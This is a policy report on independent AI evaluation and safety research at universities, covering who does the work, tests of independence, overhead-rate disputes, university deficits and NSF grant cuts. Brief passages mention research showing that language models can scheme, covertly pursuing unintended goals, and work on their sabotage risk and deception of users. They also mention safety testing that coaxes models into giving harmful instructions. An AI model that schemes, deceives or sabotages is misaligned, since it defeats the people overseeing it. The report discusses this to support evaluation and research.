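# Can financially strained universities remain a base for independent AI evaluation and safety research?

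## What independent AI evaluation needs and what universities bring to it

Independent AI evaluation is the testing of AI systems by people whom the developer does not control, pay according to results, or stop from publishing. Today it focuses mainly on the general-purpose models behind products such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. The companies that build these models, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, also test them, usually with more staff and computing power than any outsider has. But they also sell the models, and NTIA, the US Commerce Department's agency for telecommunications and information policy, has noted that organisations may judge themselves more leniently than an external evaluator would.

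Demand for outside testing grew quickly in 2026. On 29 September the White House released an accord under which large AI companies agreed to bring in external auditors or evaluators to check their safeguards. Desai (2026), who heads a firm that sells such assessments, points out in the opinion article *Schellman CEO* that the accord leaves open who qualifies to do the work and what independence requires. University researchers already do some of this testing. With many universities short of money, how much they can continue to do depends on what the work involves and what resources it uses.

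### Evaluation, audits and alignment research

AI evaluation means testing an AI system to measure what it can do, how it behaves and what harm it could cause. To learn how a chatbot treats users who describe an eating disorder, for example, a research group might write several hundred messages that such users might send. It would put each one to the model many times, because the same message can draw different replies. Clinicians, or a second model following written criteria, would grade the replies, and the group would report how often the chatbot encouraged the disorder. Transluce, a nonprofit evaluator, has published a report on mental health for which it tested OpenAI's GPT-4o.

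OpenAI sorts most of the claims that evaluations can support into three groups: whether a model can plausibly do something, how well its safeguards hold up against a given attack, and how several models compare under equal conditions. Evaluators increasingly also measure propensities, meaning what a model tends to do (deceive its user, for instance) rather than what it could do if pushed. A test can show that a dangerous ability exists, but a test that finds nothing may have been too weak, so the worst behaviour evaluators find is a lower bound on the worst the system could produce. UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, considers the science still too young for independent evaluations to certify a system as safe.

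An AI audit evaluates a system, or a developer's claims about it, against a stated standard or question. In 2025 Anthropic wrote a report on the risk of sabotage by two of its models, Claude Opus 4 and 4.1. METR, a nonprofit evaluator, then reviewed the company's method and the evidence behind the report, including test results and descriptions of the safeguards. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler et al., 2026) counts this review among the first audits to reach the lowest of its four proposed levels of assurance. The paper defines audits more strictly than the definition above, requiring deep access to non-public information. Much of what academics call auditing relies on public products and would not qualify, although the paper credits academics and interest groups with a significant record of audits that had an effect.

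Alignment research tries to make AI systems pursue what their developers and users intend. One target is scheming, in which a model covertly pursues goals its developers did not intend. Apollo Research's *Towards embedded evaluations for scheming propensities* (2026) recounts that the group showed in 2024 that leading models could scheme in controlled settings, and that in 2025 it worked with OpenAI to measure how far the company's alignment techniques reduced scheming. This work shows how closely alignment research and evaluation depend on each other, because without an evaluation that detects scheming, nobody could tell whether a technique against it had worked.

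### Who does the work and who pays

Four kinds of organisation do this work outside the developers' own teams: universities, nonprofit evaluators, government institutes and commercial auditors.

At universities, professors and their doctoral students test AI systems alongside teaching and other research. Tuition fees, public subsidies and endowments pay the professors, while grants from governments, foundations and companies pay for most of the students, staff and equipment. Princeton's HAL group was the only university group among the eight founding members of the AI Evaluator Forum, an association that evaluators set up in December 2025 to agree on common standards. Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models runs the Holistic Evaluation of Language Models, which compares many models on the same tests. According to Stanford HAI's *Strengthening AI Accountability Through Better Third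 Party Evaluations*, an OpenAI representative cited the company's collaboration on that project as an example of the independent research OpenAI supports.

Nonprofit evaluators such as METR, Transluce and SecureBio, which specialises in biological risks, rely on donations and, in some cases, on payments or free computing credits from AI companies. They are small. Brundage and colleagues put METR at 21 to 50 staff and Apollo Research at 15 to 20.

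Taxpayers fund government institutes. UK AISI reports more than 100 technical staff and £66 million a year, and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), has substantially less. Both have tested models before release and found safety problems that the developers then fixed.

Commercial auditors normally charge the company whose systems they examine. Schellman, the firm Desai runs, is one of them, and Anthropic has engaged the consultancy Accenture as an evaluator. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Going pro* (2025) described the wider AI assurance trade as fragmented and largely ad hoc.

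Brundage and colleagues estimated in January 2026 that the specialised nonprofits and government institutes together had only a few hundred full-time employees working on the most capable models. The estimate excludes university groups, whose members mostly divide their time between evaluation and other work, and it predates the autumn's commitments. Still, it suggests that a few dozen active university laboratories would be a sizeable addition to the field.

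### What a university project uses

A project needs people, money, computing power, access to models, and the legal freedom to test them and publish the results.

Independent evaluation needs people who can build tests, run them on large models and tell a real finding from an artefact of the set-up. AI companies want the same skills. Hatheway (2026), in the opinion article *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models*, reports that nearly 70 per cent of new AI PhDs go directly into the private sector, drawn by pay that universities cannot match. Her figure covers all of AI, not just evaluation, but evaluators recruit from the same pool.

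Research groups need money for stipends, salaries and equipment. A share of most grants, called overhead or indirect costs, goes to shared buildings, administration and services. Groups also need computing power, because they may have to run a model through thousands of tasks, some of them hours long. Brundage and colleagues observe that outside assessors generally have a fraction of the computing budget of the companies they assess, and Hatheway puts the privately owned share of the world's AI computing power at nearly 80 per cent.

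Access to models ranges from black-box, where evaluators can only send inputs and read outputs, to white-box, where they can also examine the model's internal workings. GovAI's *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* recommends embedding evaluators inside companies, where they also have access to systems, staff and documents.

Evaluators need legal freedom because testing a model's defences often means doing what its terms of use forbid, such as coaxing it into giving harmful instructions. Researchers who try this can lose their accounts or be sued unless the company has offered a safe harbor, a promise not to do either in response to good-faith safety testing. The freedom to publish can be harder to secure. Companies usually grant deeper access under confidential contracts that they negotiate case by case, and those contracts often limit what evaluators may disclose.

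A surplus of one input rarely makes up for a shortage of another. A grant can't buy access to a model that a company withholds, and early access is of little use to a group with nobody free to test the model. Evaluators who test a model before release seldom get more than a few weeks, and often only days, so they need staff and computing power in place before they get access.

### What is distinctive about a university

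Tenure is a permanent appointment that a university can normally end only for serious misconduct or in exceptional circumstances, such as a financial emergency. It exists to protect scholars who reach unwelcome conclusions. The AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter that many professors signed, asks AI companies for comparable safeguards for embedded evaluators, namely protection from retaliation and funding they can count on even after unflattering findings. A tenured professor already has part of this from an employer other than the company under test. But tenure covers the professor's job, not the grant, and it does not extend to the doctoral students and postdoctoral researchers who run most of the experiments. Britain abolished tenure for new appointments in the late 1980s, although permanent contracts remain common there.

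In peer review, other specialists examine a paper before a journal or conference publishes it. Journals also have rules on conflicts of interest. *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) compares these rules with AEF-1, the AI Evaluator Forum's standard of independence. The AEF-1 checklist includes a question on whether evaluation staff work for the developer or a direct competitor at the time of the evaluation, while PNAS counts competing interests from the 48 months before submission. Bak-Coleman's most pointed example is METR's assessment of Anthropic in November 2026. One evaluator was in talks with Anthropic about a job, and METR could still answer "No" to the question on employment. METR disclosed the talks publicly, so the weakness is in the checklist. A journal's rule would also have covered a former employee or a recent consultant. University researchers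 do not always work under such rules either, since much AI research circulates as preprints long before any journal accepts it.

Academic careers depend on open publication, and many research universities refuse contracts that give a sponsor a veto over results. Publication lets other researchers repeat a test, find its mistakes or run it on the next model. Some material should stay private, such as test questions about chemical weapons or methods for defeating safeguards. UK AISI has summarised a proposal from Canada's government institute that evaluators clearly state a test's purpose and method but withhold details that would help someone misuse it or would contaminate later tests.

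Universities also train students, which nonprofits, institutes and auditors do not do on any significant scale. Those organisations therefore hire people whose doctorates others funded, and a fall in doctoral places would leave them with fewer candidates a few years later.

Finally, a university neither sells an AI model nor oversees a particular one, so its researchers can choose questions that no client or ministry has ordered. When companies share non-public information with evaluators, the evaluations concentrate on biological, chemical, nuclear and cyber risks and on deception. Hatheway notes that CAISI largely focuses on national security and works through voluntary agreements with developers. She argues for a network of research institutes at universities or nonprofits, with their own computing resources and stable funding, that would also examine matters such as data privacy and the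 integrity of information. Much of the evaluation work that draws on confidential information is done by the companies or by vendors they selected. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) says that AI safety claims rest entirely on such evaluations, which is too strong, given what academics and government institutes publish.

Universities are limited mostly by slow hiring, short grants and staff turnover. A search for a professor commonly takes most of an academic year, and the new professor then needs another year or more to recruit students and win a first grant. Public research grants often last about three years, so a group starts its next application when the current project is barely half done. Doctoral students leave after three or four years in Britain and five or six in the United States, and postdoctoral researchers leave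 sooner. When the student who built a set of tests graduates, the working knowledge of the software tends to be lost, and professors earn little credit for maintaining old tests. A three-year grant suits a long study of why models deceive, but it suits a request to examine a new model within two weeks very poorly.

### Capacity, independence and continuity

Readers can use three tests to compare a university group with the alternatives and to judge how a particular cut or gift affects it.

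Capacity is a group's ability to do the work. It depends on having all five inputs at the same time, and on the question being studied. A group with two students and a modest budget may be able to measure bias in a public chatbot but unable to check a company's claim about its internal safeguards.

Evaluators are independent if their findings can go against their funder. The standard warning comes from financial auditing. Before the energy company Enron collapsed, it paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, about $25 million for auditing and $27 million for consulting, which gave the firm strong reasons to keep its client happy. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) accordingly rules out evaluators who hold equity in the company or depend on it financially. The Forum's letter adds that evaluators need full editorial control and must not accept payment contingent on their findings.

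An evaluator can follow all of these rules and still be influenced by the companies it evaluates. If it hopes to see a company's next model, it has a reason to stay on good terms with that company, whoever funds its work. Donations from company employees raise a related difficulty. According to Transluce's *Independence and Transparency Policy*, Anthropic employees gave 32 per cent of Transluce's revenue in 2025 and OpenAI employees gave 6 per cent, all from their personal holdings and without restrictions, while the companies themselves gave nothing. Transluce allows no funder editorial control. Bak-Coleman (2026) argues in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* that such ties are grounds for doubting whether the public will accept nonprofit evaluators as independent, whatever the integrity of their staff.

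The objection applies to universities too. Bak-Coleman's examples include a Georgetown University centre that took money from donors in the effective altruism movement, which has funded much of the nonprofit work on AI risk. Hatheway observes that relying on companies for computing power shapes the questions academics ask. A laboratory that depends on federal grants may be free to criticise OpenAI but have good reason to be careful about criticising a federal agency.

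Continuity is whether the group will exist in five years. Brundage and colleagues warn that AI systems change so often that an audit's conclusions can mislead within days or weeks. Evaluators therefore have to repeat comparable tests over time. Older fields of inspection built institutions for this purpose. An article in Tech Policy Press traces the German inspection body TÜV to an association that more than 20 entrepreneurs founded to inspect and insure steam boilers. The system that grew out of it now covers vehicles and medical devices.

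A group can do well on one of these tests and badly on another, and the same funding can help on one while hurting on another. A one-year gift from a company may double the number of students who can run evaluations, but it also gives the group a reason to avoid offending the donor before renewal. A permanent professorship secures one salary for decades but pays for no computing time.

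## How university deficits reach research groups

A research university has several sources of income, most of which come with conditions. Students pay tuition. State governments give their public universities a yearly appropriation. Past donors' gifts make up the endowment, which the university invests, spending a few per cent of it each year. Governments, foundations and companies pay for particular projects through grants and contracts, usually adding a percentage for overhead.

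A university must spend a grant for chatbot testing on that work and a gift for an engineering building on that building. When money runs short, administrators can move only unrestricted funds, mainly tuition, the state appropriation and part of the endowment income. These funds also cover research costs that sponsors don't pay. A fall in student numbers can therefore shrink an AI laboratory even if it keeps all its grants.

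### Why research needs a subsidy

US universities spent $117.7 billion on research in the 2024 fiscal year, according to *Higher education R&D expenditures, by source of funds*, a table from NCSES, the federal government's science statistics agency. The federal government paid 55 per cent of it. Universities were the second-largest source, with $30.2 billion, or 26 per cent, while companies and nonprofit organisations each gave less than 6 per cent. Of the universities' own money, $21.3 billion paid for research directly and $1.9 billion covered the share of project costs they had promised sponsors they would pay. The remaining $7.1 billion covered overhead that no sponsor reimbursed.

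The $21.3 billion includes money that small groups depend on. Oklahoma State University's instructions for the survey count start-up, seed and bridge funding as research spending. Start-up money equips a new professor's laboratory, seed money pays for a pilot study, and bridge money keeps people employed between grants. Contracts seldom guarantee seed or bridge money, so a university can stop it from one year to the next.

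Universities were already paying more each year before the federal cuts began. Their research spending from their own funds rose 9.1 per cent between 2023 and 2024, according to the Association of American Universities, which represents leading research universities. The real total is probably higher. *Fully Accounting for America's Research Investments*, in Issues in Science and Technology, notes that the survey omits estimates of professors' time and that reporting varies greatly between universities. The University of Michigan and the University of Washington are similar institutions, but Michigan attributes 35 per cent of its research spending to its own funds and Washington 7 per cent. A group of research-policy experts concluded in the Berkeley Policy Institute's *Project on the Future of the US University Research Enterprise* (2026) that this course was slowly becoming unsustainable,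 and that actual and threatened federal cuts turned it into an urgent crisis at many universities.

### What overhead pays for

US universities cannot sensibly divide the cost of a laboratory's electricity, network, payroll office and contract lawyers among individual projects, so each university negotiates an overhead rate with the federal government. The rate usually holds for two to four years, and most agencies apply it to all the grants they give that university.

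A grant with $1,000,000 of direct costs (the project's own salaries, equipment and supplies) brings the university $550,000 of overhead at a rate of 55 per cent and $150,000 at 15 per cent. The building costs the same to run at either rate, so at the lower one the university must find $400,000 elsewhere or provide less.

The gap on a real grant is usually smaller, because the rate applies to only part of the direct costs. Federal rules exclude equipment, doctoral students' tuition and most of the money a university passes on to partner institutions. Suppose the million dollars includes $150,000 for servers and $200,000 for tuition. The rate then applies to $650,000 and yields $357,500 at 55 per cent or $97,500 at 15 per cent, a gap of $260,000. The Congressional Research Service's *NIH Indirect Costs Policy for Research Grants* (2026) cites a study of 354 institutions in which negotiated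 rates averaged 58 per cent but effective rates averaged only 42 per cent. An AI group that buys its own hardware therefore brings in relatively little overhead, even though its machines need power, cooling and maintenance.

Many private foundations pay 15 per cent or less for overhead, though this isn't directly comparable with federal rates because foundations let grantees charge some items directly that federal agencies treat as overhead. In *Trump's budget cuts threaten AI research, top scientists warn*, Goldman (2025) reports that Kyunghyun Cho, a professor of computer science at New York University, believes foundations and companies often follow the federal rate, so sponsors seem to vary. Where a foundation does pay 15 per cent, its grant can leave the university with much the same gap as a federal cap would, and a university short of money has less reason to welcome it.

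Cho also gave a reason why governments pay overhead. Universities don't have to do federally supported research, and without reimbursement they might spend their tuition income on teaching alone.

### Where the 15 per cent cap stands

No general 15 per cent cap on indirect cost rates is in force. Four federal agencies tried to impose one in 2025, beginning on 7 February with the National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funds medical research. The attempt by the National Science Foundation (NSF) mattered most to AI researchers, because it is the main federal funder of basic computer science at universities. Universities, their associations and several states sued, and judges ruled against all four caps. *Trump Administration Forgoes Appeal in NIH F&A Rates Case* (2026), from FABBS, a federation of behavioural and brain science societies, reports that negotiated rates did not change in 2025.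 The dates below come from FABBS, the Congressional Research Service, the law firm Venable and the Association of American Universities (AAU), which was a plaintiff and has published updates on the Energy Department, Defense Department and other cases.

| Agency | Ruling against the cap | How the case ended |
|---|---|---|
| NIH | April 2025; appeals court agreed on 5 January 2026 | The government did not go to the Supreme Court |
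| NSF | 20 June 2025 | The government dropped its appeal |
| Energy Department | 30 June 2025 | The government dropped its appeal in March 2026 |
| Defense Department | 10 October 2025 | The government dropped its appeal in February 2026 |

Venable's *First Circuit Holds NIH Rate Caps Unlawful* (2026) describes the appeals court's two reasons for ruling against the cap. Every year since 2018, Congress has included a clause barring such changes in the health department's budget law, and the cap also conflicted with the department's own grant regulations. But Congress can drop the clause, and the executive branch can rewrite the regulations.

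The Trump administration has taken steps towards both. Its budget request for the 2027 fiscal year again proposed a 15 per cent cap at the NIH and asked Congress to delete the clause. In May 2026 the White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB) proposed new government-wide rules for federal grants. The Association of Public and Land-grant Universities' *Summary of Uniform Guidance Issues* notes that the proposal would not change how overhead rates are negotiated, though OMB may ask for information on the subject later.

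The proposal could still push overhead down. Agencies would prefer applicants with lower overhead rates, all else being equal, according to *OMB Proposed Rule on Uniform Guidance* (2026), a briefing by the university associations COGR, AAU and APLU. A university with a rate of 60 per cent would then be under pressure to accept less, and it would have no cap to challenge in court. Under the proposal, grants could also pay journal fees only with prior approval or where the law required it, and conference costs only if the agency expressly agreed. Computer scientists publish much of their work at conferences, so a group that had evaluated a model might need the agency's consent, or other money, to present its findings.

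OMB cannot make the rule final before mid-December 2026, because Congress froze it in the stopgap budget law that runs until 11 December (Nonprofit Brief, *What the Continuing Resolution Means for Your Federal Grants*, 2026). The NSF and the Education Department have nonetheless proposed similar rules, which more than 100 organisations told Congress contradict the freeze (Knott, *AAU and Others Warn Congress That Trump Is Changing Grant Rules*, 2026). The Senate's budget bills for 2027 would hold agencies to the rates negotiated for 2024. Stand Up for Science Foundation's *Guardrails and Oversight in the Senate FY27 Appropriations Bills* calls this a meaningful constraint on OMB, but the bills would not block the rule itself, and Congress has not yet passed them.

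University associations have proposed a replacement called the FAIR model, under which each grant would pay for the overhead it causes. They want Congress to adopt it for the whole government with a two-year transition. Until that happens, the negotiated rates remain, and the cap has affected universities mainly as a risk to plan for. The University of Connecticut expected to lose at least $35 million a year under the cap. *How academia is dealing with federal cuts to scientific research* (Rock-Torcivia, 2026) repeated that estimate in May as if the cap were in force, although the courts had already blocked it.

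### Where the 2026 deficits come from

Since the caps never took effect, other causes explain the job cuts that US universities announced in 2026. At many public universities the main cause is lower tuition income. University of Oregon administrators attribute a multi-year budget gap of about $65 million to a fall in students from other states, who pay higher fees than Oregonians. Moody (2026), in *Personnel Cuts Impact Both Public and Private Campuses*, reports that Oregon plans to cut more than 100 jobs, about a third of them vacant, and to end several graduate programmes. The University of Maine was preparing to lay off staff and faculty over a projected $19 million shortfall, part of which it hoped to recover through better enrolment (Unglesbee, 2026, *University of Maine preparing for staff and faculty layoffs*). Commonwealth University of Pennsylvania has a $17 million deficit and may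 lay off up to 100 staff and 75 faculty.

The University of Utah plans to cut 285 to 855 positions by June 2027, although its leaders describe it as financially strong, with healthy margins. They cite state lawmakers who want savings moved into priority programmes, less federal research money, and expenses that grow faster than revenue (Moody 2026, *Some Campuses Announced Massive Personnel Cuts in September*). A university can therefore cut jobs without having a deficit, and some groups may gain from the cuts.

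The number of new international students at US colleges also fell by 17 per cent in autumn 2025, according to the Institute of International Education. This matters to AI research because international students make up most of the full-time graduate students in American computer science departments, and those on master's courses usually pay their own fees. Enrolment in master's programmes in science, engineering and health fell 5 per cent between 2024 and 2025, to 481,200, according to NSF figures reported by Quinn (2026) in *New, Full-Time Enrollees in Science, Health Grad Programs Dropped 10% Last Year*.

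A July 2025 law raised the federal tax on the endowment income of wealthy private universities from a flat 1.4 per cent to as much as 8 per cent. The top rate applies to those that hold more than $2 million per student. At that rate, the annual tax on $1 billion of taxable income rises from $14 million to $80 million. *Responding to new realities in US science and technology* estimates that about half of what endowments pay out supports undergraduates and a quarter supports research. Stanford cited the tax and lower federal research support when it cut $140 million from its 2025–26 budget and laid off 363 people.

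### From the budget office to the laboratory

The quickest way for a university facing a shortfall to save money is to leave vacant jobs unfilled. Stanford froze staff hiring in February 2025, months before it announced layoffs, and a third of Oregon's planned cuts are posts that are already empty. A freeze saves money wherever people happen to leave, so if a department's only AI safety professor takes a job at a company, the post stays empty and the research ends without anyone having decided to end it. Oregon will not lay off tenure-track professors, but 61 of them have signed up for a retirement programme that will reduce their number over the next two years.

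American departments commonly promise new doctoral students about five years of support, which is longer than most grants last, so a department unsure of its income admits fewer. New graduate enrolment at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) fell by almost 20 per cent, and some professors at Harvard have turned away students who asked to join their laboratories. Smaller intakes take time to reduce the total number of doctoral students. The number of graduate students in science, engineering and health fell by about 21,800 between 2024 and 2025, but the number of master's students fell by at least as much, so the number of doctoral students probably held steady or rose slightly. First-time, full-time enrolment fell by about 10 per cent. Some of that fall is also in master's courses, but any missing doctoral students will leave laboratories short-handed for years, because they would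 have done most of their research in 2028 and after.

Universities can also merge departments or close their smaller programmes. A merger saves money on administrators, but the remaining professors often take over the courses of those who leave and have less time for research. Mergers affect AI audits more than they affect most computer science research. A study of how chatbots treat vulnerable users may need a psychologist, a linguist and a lawyer, and small departments in those subjects are easier to merge than engineering.

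Cuts to support staff reach research groups faster than any of this. The University of Southern California, which shed more than 900 jobs in 2025, began laying off 65 workers at its engineering school in 2026. Tulsa is cutting 9 per cent of its staff, mostly in central administration, and Seton Hall has eliminated 46 administrative positions. No faculty lost their jobs at Tulsa, but professors rely on administrators for much of what a project needs. A research office submits grant applications and negotiates contracts with AI companies over access to models. An ethics board reviews tests that involve human subjects, and technicians run the shared computing cluster. If a company offers a model for two weeks before release and the university takes six weeks to approve the contract, the group loses its chance to test the model before release. Less visibly, the university can put off replacing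 shared computers, so groups wait longer for machines that are too old for current models.

A lack of bridge money, which covers salaries between grants, does the most damage to an existing team. Universities often pay only a small part of an academic researcher's salary, sometimes as little as 5 to 10 per cent by Goldman's account, and grants cover the rest. Suppose a professor has three doctoral students who cost $90,000 a year each and a postdoctoral researcher who costs $110,000. If one grant ends in September and the next begins in March, the professor needs $190,000 to keep the team for those six months. A department with reserves might lend or give that sum, but one that has been told to cut spending will probably refuse. The postdoctoral researcher, who has the most marketable skills, is then the most likely to leave. These gaps have become more common because the NSF awarded far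 fewer grants than usual in the 2026 fiscal year.

When Harvard faced federal cuts of more than $2.2 billion, it set aside $250 million, about a ninth of the threatened loss, to support research on campus. Few other universities could have provided as much, and a public university with a deficit like Maine's has little to set aside.

### Britain, Canada and Australia

British universities lose money on research by design. The main public funder, UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), normally pays 80 per cent of a project's full cost, including overhead, and many charities pay less. Universities cover the rest, largely from international students' fees. UK universities lost £6.2 billion on research in 2023–24, according to *Policy update* (Bridges, 2026), a briefing for the Academy of Social Sciences. Bridges also reports a survey of finance leaders at 74 English universities, in which 35.6 per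 cent said they were reducing support for research facilities and equipment, and 36.8 per cent said they were scaling back internal research consortia. The Office for Students, which regulates English universities, found in 2025 that more than two in five institutions expected a deficit.

Public money will not close the British funding gap. UKRI plans to spend £3.65 billion on curiosity-driven research in 2026–27 and £3.64 billion in 2029–30, which is a cut after inflation. Its spending on government priorities will rise over the same period. That may favour AI projects that ministers want, but it gives less help to groups that choose their own questions.

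The Canadian government has cut international student numbers, planning for 305,900 new arrivals in 2025 and 155,000 in 2026. The University of Waterloo, one of the country's strongest in computer science and a place where AI research is a main activity, projected a deficit of C$75 million for 2024–25. The government pays research overhead through a separate fund that reimburses a smaller share as a university's grant income grows, so the largest research universities recover the least per grant dollar.

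In Australia, the national research council's grants do not include overhead. Universities receive separate block grants for overhead, but these fall well short of the cost, and international student fees cover much of the rest. About two-thirds of universities in the sector's main association, Universities Australia, ran deficits in 2023, by the association's count. The Australian National University then set out to cut its yearly costs by A$250 million. The outlook for fee income has since improved somewhat, because the government raised its planning limit on new overseas students from 270,000 for 2025 to 295,000 for 2026.

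### Whether the strain falls on AI safety research

Colleges that close host almost no AI evaluation or safety research. Limestone University in South Carolina closed in 2025, and Siena Heights University in Michigan and Trinity Christian College in Illinois both announced that the 2025–26 academic year would be their last. All three were small private institutions that depended on tuition and had no doctoral programme in computer science. Universities that spend less than $1 million a year on research, which NCSES surveys with a short form, together account for about 0.14 per cent of the national total. If all of them closed, the statistics on AI research would hardly change. The closures do hurt students and towns, and they remove teaching jobs that some new PhDs would have taken.

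The universities that host AI safety groups are in no danger of closing, but several are cutting their budgets. Stanford, home of the Holistic Evaluation of Language Models, made its $140 million cut in the same year that Princeton, home of the HAL group, told its departments to plan for permanent reductions. MIT, where researchers compile a public database of AI risks, reports that research paid for by outside sponsors has shrunk by 10 per cent. These universities depend heavily on federal grants, and their endowments expose them to the new tax. Cho warned that AI research would not be exempt from cuts to overhead, since every field relies on the same buildings and offices.

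Research spending has grown at other large research universities. Arizona State University spent $1.137 billion on research in the 2025 fiscal year, $134 million more than the year before, according to ASU News' *ASU research expenditures climb to nearly $1.14 billion* (2026). That year ended in June 2025, so it includes only the first months of the federal cuts. Pennsylvania State University spent a record $1.48 billion in the 2025–26 fiscal year, an increase of $32.2 million (Penn State, 2026). Spending at its Applied Research Laboratory, which works largely for the Defense Department, grew by $48.2 million, so research spending in the rest of the university fell by about $16 million. Penn State's trustees have also voted to close seven of its smaller campuses after the spring of 2027.

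AI funding may also be spared the wider cuts. In September 2026 Nike co-founder Phil Knight gave the University of Oregon $1 billion, the largest gift in its history, and reserved it for an engineering college. The gift won't reduce the university's $65 million budget gap, so the college may soon be hiring while other parts of the university shrink. Utah's plan to move savings into priority programmes could also favour AI, since the university committed $100 million to a responsible-AI initiative in 2023.

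No official statistics separate AI safety research from the rest of computer science, so nobody can measure directly how much of it the deficits have cut. The available evidence suggests that engineering is better protected than subjects that study AI's effects on people. Boston University laid off 120 staff in July 2025 and closed about as many vacant posts, citing federal cuts and falling graduate enrolment among its reasons. It had already stopped admitting doctoral students for 2025–26 in a dozen humanities and social science programmes, including philosophy, linguistics and sociology, after a new contract with its graduate workers raised the cost of each place. Its computer science programme was not on the list. A university that makes this choice will train fewer people who can judge whether a chatbot manipulates its users, though it can still train people to measure whether a model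 writes dangerous code.

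## Public grants for AI research since 2025

The National Science Foundation (NSF), the main source of basic research grants for American computer scientists, made far fewer new awards than usual in 2025 and 2026, although Congress barely cut its budget.

### What a public grant buys

An average NSF grant lasts three years, according to the science magazine Eos, and most of the money pays for people. Zhang (2026), in *Astronomy, Materials Science Awards Plummet at NSF*, quotes the astronomer Marcel Agüeros, who says that an ordinary grant is "primarily to pay junior researchers to work on projects". Computer science grants are similar. NSF's main call for proposals in the field, *Computer and Information Science and Engineering (CISE): Future Computing Research*, offers $280 million for about 600 awards, or roughly $470,000 each. After overhead, a three-year award of that size might leave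 $110,000 a year, enough for one doctoral student, some travel and a little of the professor's summer salary. A professor with a team of four therefore needs several such grants at once.

Researchers choose their own topics. *Top U.S. science funder slows research grants to universities* (Garisto, 2026) explains that independent scientists then judge the proposal, an NSF programme officer recommends it and the agency's leadership approves it. Monmouth University's *The National Science Foundation* reports that 19 per cent of proposals succeed.

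The main advantage of this process for AI evaluation is that no AI company can veto a project. A group can propose three years of work on why chatbots flatter their users, and the student's salary continues even if the results embarrass a developer. The government can still end grants, and in 2025 it did so on a large scale.

### Grants that NSF ended or froze in 2025

In April 2025 NSF began ending grants that no longer fitted the administration's priorities. By 21 May it had ended 1,752, worth $1.4 billion, according to COSSA's *NSF Releases List of Terminated Grants* (2025). Science education accounted for 839 of these grants and 65 per cent of the money. In November The Guardian (2025) reported that a judge had let the cuts stand while a lawsuit over them continued. By then NSF had ended nearly 2,000 grants, of which 420 were running again. Reinstatement did not always save a project,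 and NSF's *Updates on Priorities* includes guidance for universities whose lead researcher left before the money came back.

Computer science lost relatively few grants. *NSF Summary*, by Grant Witness, a nonprofit that tracks disrupted grants, lists 1,043 terminations. Of these, 85 grants worth $44.6 million were in computer science, or about 8 per cent of the terminations. NSF's own list is longer, so the number for computer science is probably higher.

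Some of the terminated projects studied how AI affects the public. The roughly 430 grants that NSF ended in April included work on detecting deepfakes, according to Kelley and DiMolfetta's *NSF cancels over 400 grants covering disinformation, deepfakes and STEM education*. Casey Fiesler, an information scientist at the University of Colorado Boulder, lost a grant for research on AI literacy more than a year early and received no official explanation. In Miller and Zimmer's *National Science Foundation terminates hundreds of active research awards*, she says she had thought this grant was the safe one. Such terminations give professors who depend on NSF a reason to avoid politically sensitive questions, such as whether chatbots spread election falsehoods.

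The government also froze grants to whole universities. At the end of July 2025 it suspended $584 million of research grants to the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA), alleging antisemitism and illegal affirmative action, among other things. UCLA's chancellor denied the allegations. Shan (2025) counted 280 suspended NSF grants with about $90 million unspent in *NSF Grant Suspensions at UCLA total $90M lost in value*. Of these, 65 were in computer science and were originally worth $32.5 million. Six came from NSF's Robust Intelligence programme, which funds general AI research, and six from Secure and Trustworthy Cyberspace, which funds work on security and privacy. Neither is an AI safety programme, though a group that studies attacks on AI models could apply to either.

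A federal judge restored most of the UCLA grants in August and September, and in November she barred the government from suspending them again. Even a short freeze did lasting damage. In the Daily Bruin's *One year after $584 million federal funding freeze, UCLA research still recovering* (2026), the psychiatry professor Carrie Bearden says that graduate students and postdoctoral researchers in her laboratory lost their salaries until the grants returned. She also says that many junior professors left and that people were still leaving a year later. An AI group that pays its students from one or two grants faces the same risk.

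### Fewer new awards in 2026

NSF made about 8,650 awards in fiscal year 2025, the fewest since 1985 and down from an average of about 11,380 a year from 2021 to 2024. *NSF Is Making Fewer Grants, Threatening the Future of Scientific Discovery* (Agarwal, 2026) gives these totals and compares the first nine months of fiscal year 2026 with the same months of earlier years.

| New NSF awards, 1 October to 5 July | Average, 2021–24 | 2026 | Change |
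|---|---|---|---|
| All of NSF | 5,865 | 2,179 | −63% |
| Computer science | 838 | 474 | −43% |
| Social, behavioural and economic sciences | 357 | 38 | −89% |
| Science education | 500 | 45 | −91% |

Computer science did better than NSF as a whole, but it still made over 40 per cent fewer awards than usual. The shortfall may have narrowed after July, since NSF caught up somewhat over the summer. By early September NSF's total was a little over 40 per cent below recent years, according to Zhang, who also cites a Nature report that the agency planned to finish the year 46 per cent down. That would be about 6,100 awards. The near-collapse in social science awards also matters to AI evaluation, because psychologists and sociologists study how people respond to chatbots. The administration has proposed closing NSF's social science directorate in 2027.

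Delays add to the shortage. At one university that Agarwal's association surveyed, successful proposals now wait an average of 395 days for an award. Another reported that NSF had told a researcher to expect two grants in spring 2025, but neither arrived, and the researcher had to let go a senior postdoctoral researcher and a full-time member of staff. Universities are adjusting by training fewer people. Deng (2026) reports in *Scientists Scramble for Private Cash in Response to Fresh Funding Turbulence* that doctoral programmes at 55 leading research universities admitted 15 per cent fewer students for autumn 2026 than a year earlier.

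NSF awarded a record 2,599 graduate fellowships in 2026. A fellowship pays the student directly, so a doctoral student can use one to join an AI laboratory that has no grant of its own. But the number of awards may drop to 1,500 in 2027, according to FYI (2026), a science policy news service.

From 9 April NSF also held back new awards to Duke, Harvard, Princeton and Yale without explaining why. Garisto reports that 33 proposals from the four universities and their collaborators had waited an average of 91 days for a final step that normally takes ten. NSF lifted the hold for Duke, Harvard and Yale on 28 May. Princeton is home to the HAL evaluation group, but about 85 per cent of the stalled proposals were in mathematics, physical sciences and engineering, which leaves about five for all other subjects. The hold therefore affected few awards to AI groups, though a longer one could have left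 even the strongest universities without new federal money for computer science.

### Why awards fell when the budget did not

Congress gave NSF $8.75 billion for the 2026 fiscal year, only 3 per cent less than in 2025. The number of new awards can still fall, and NSF, its critics and the press emphasise different reasons.

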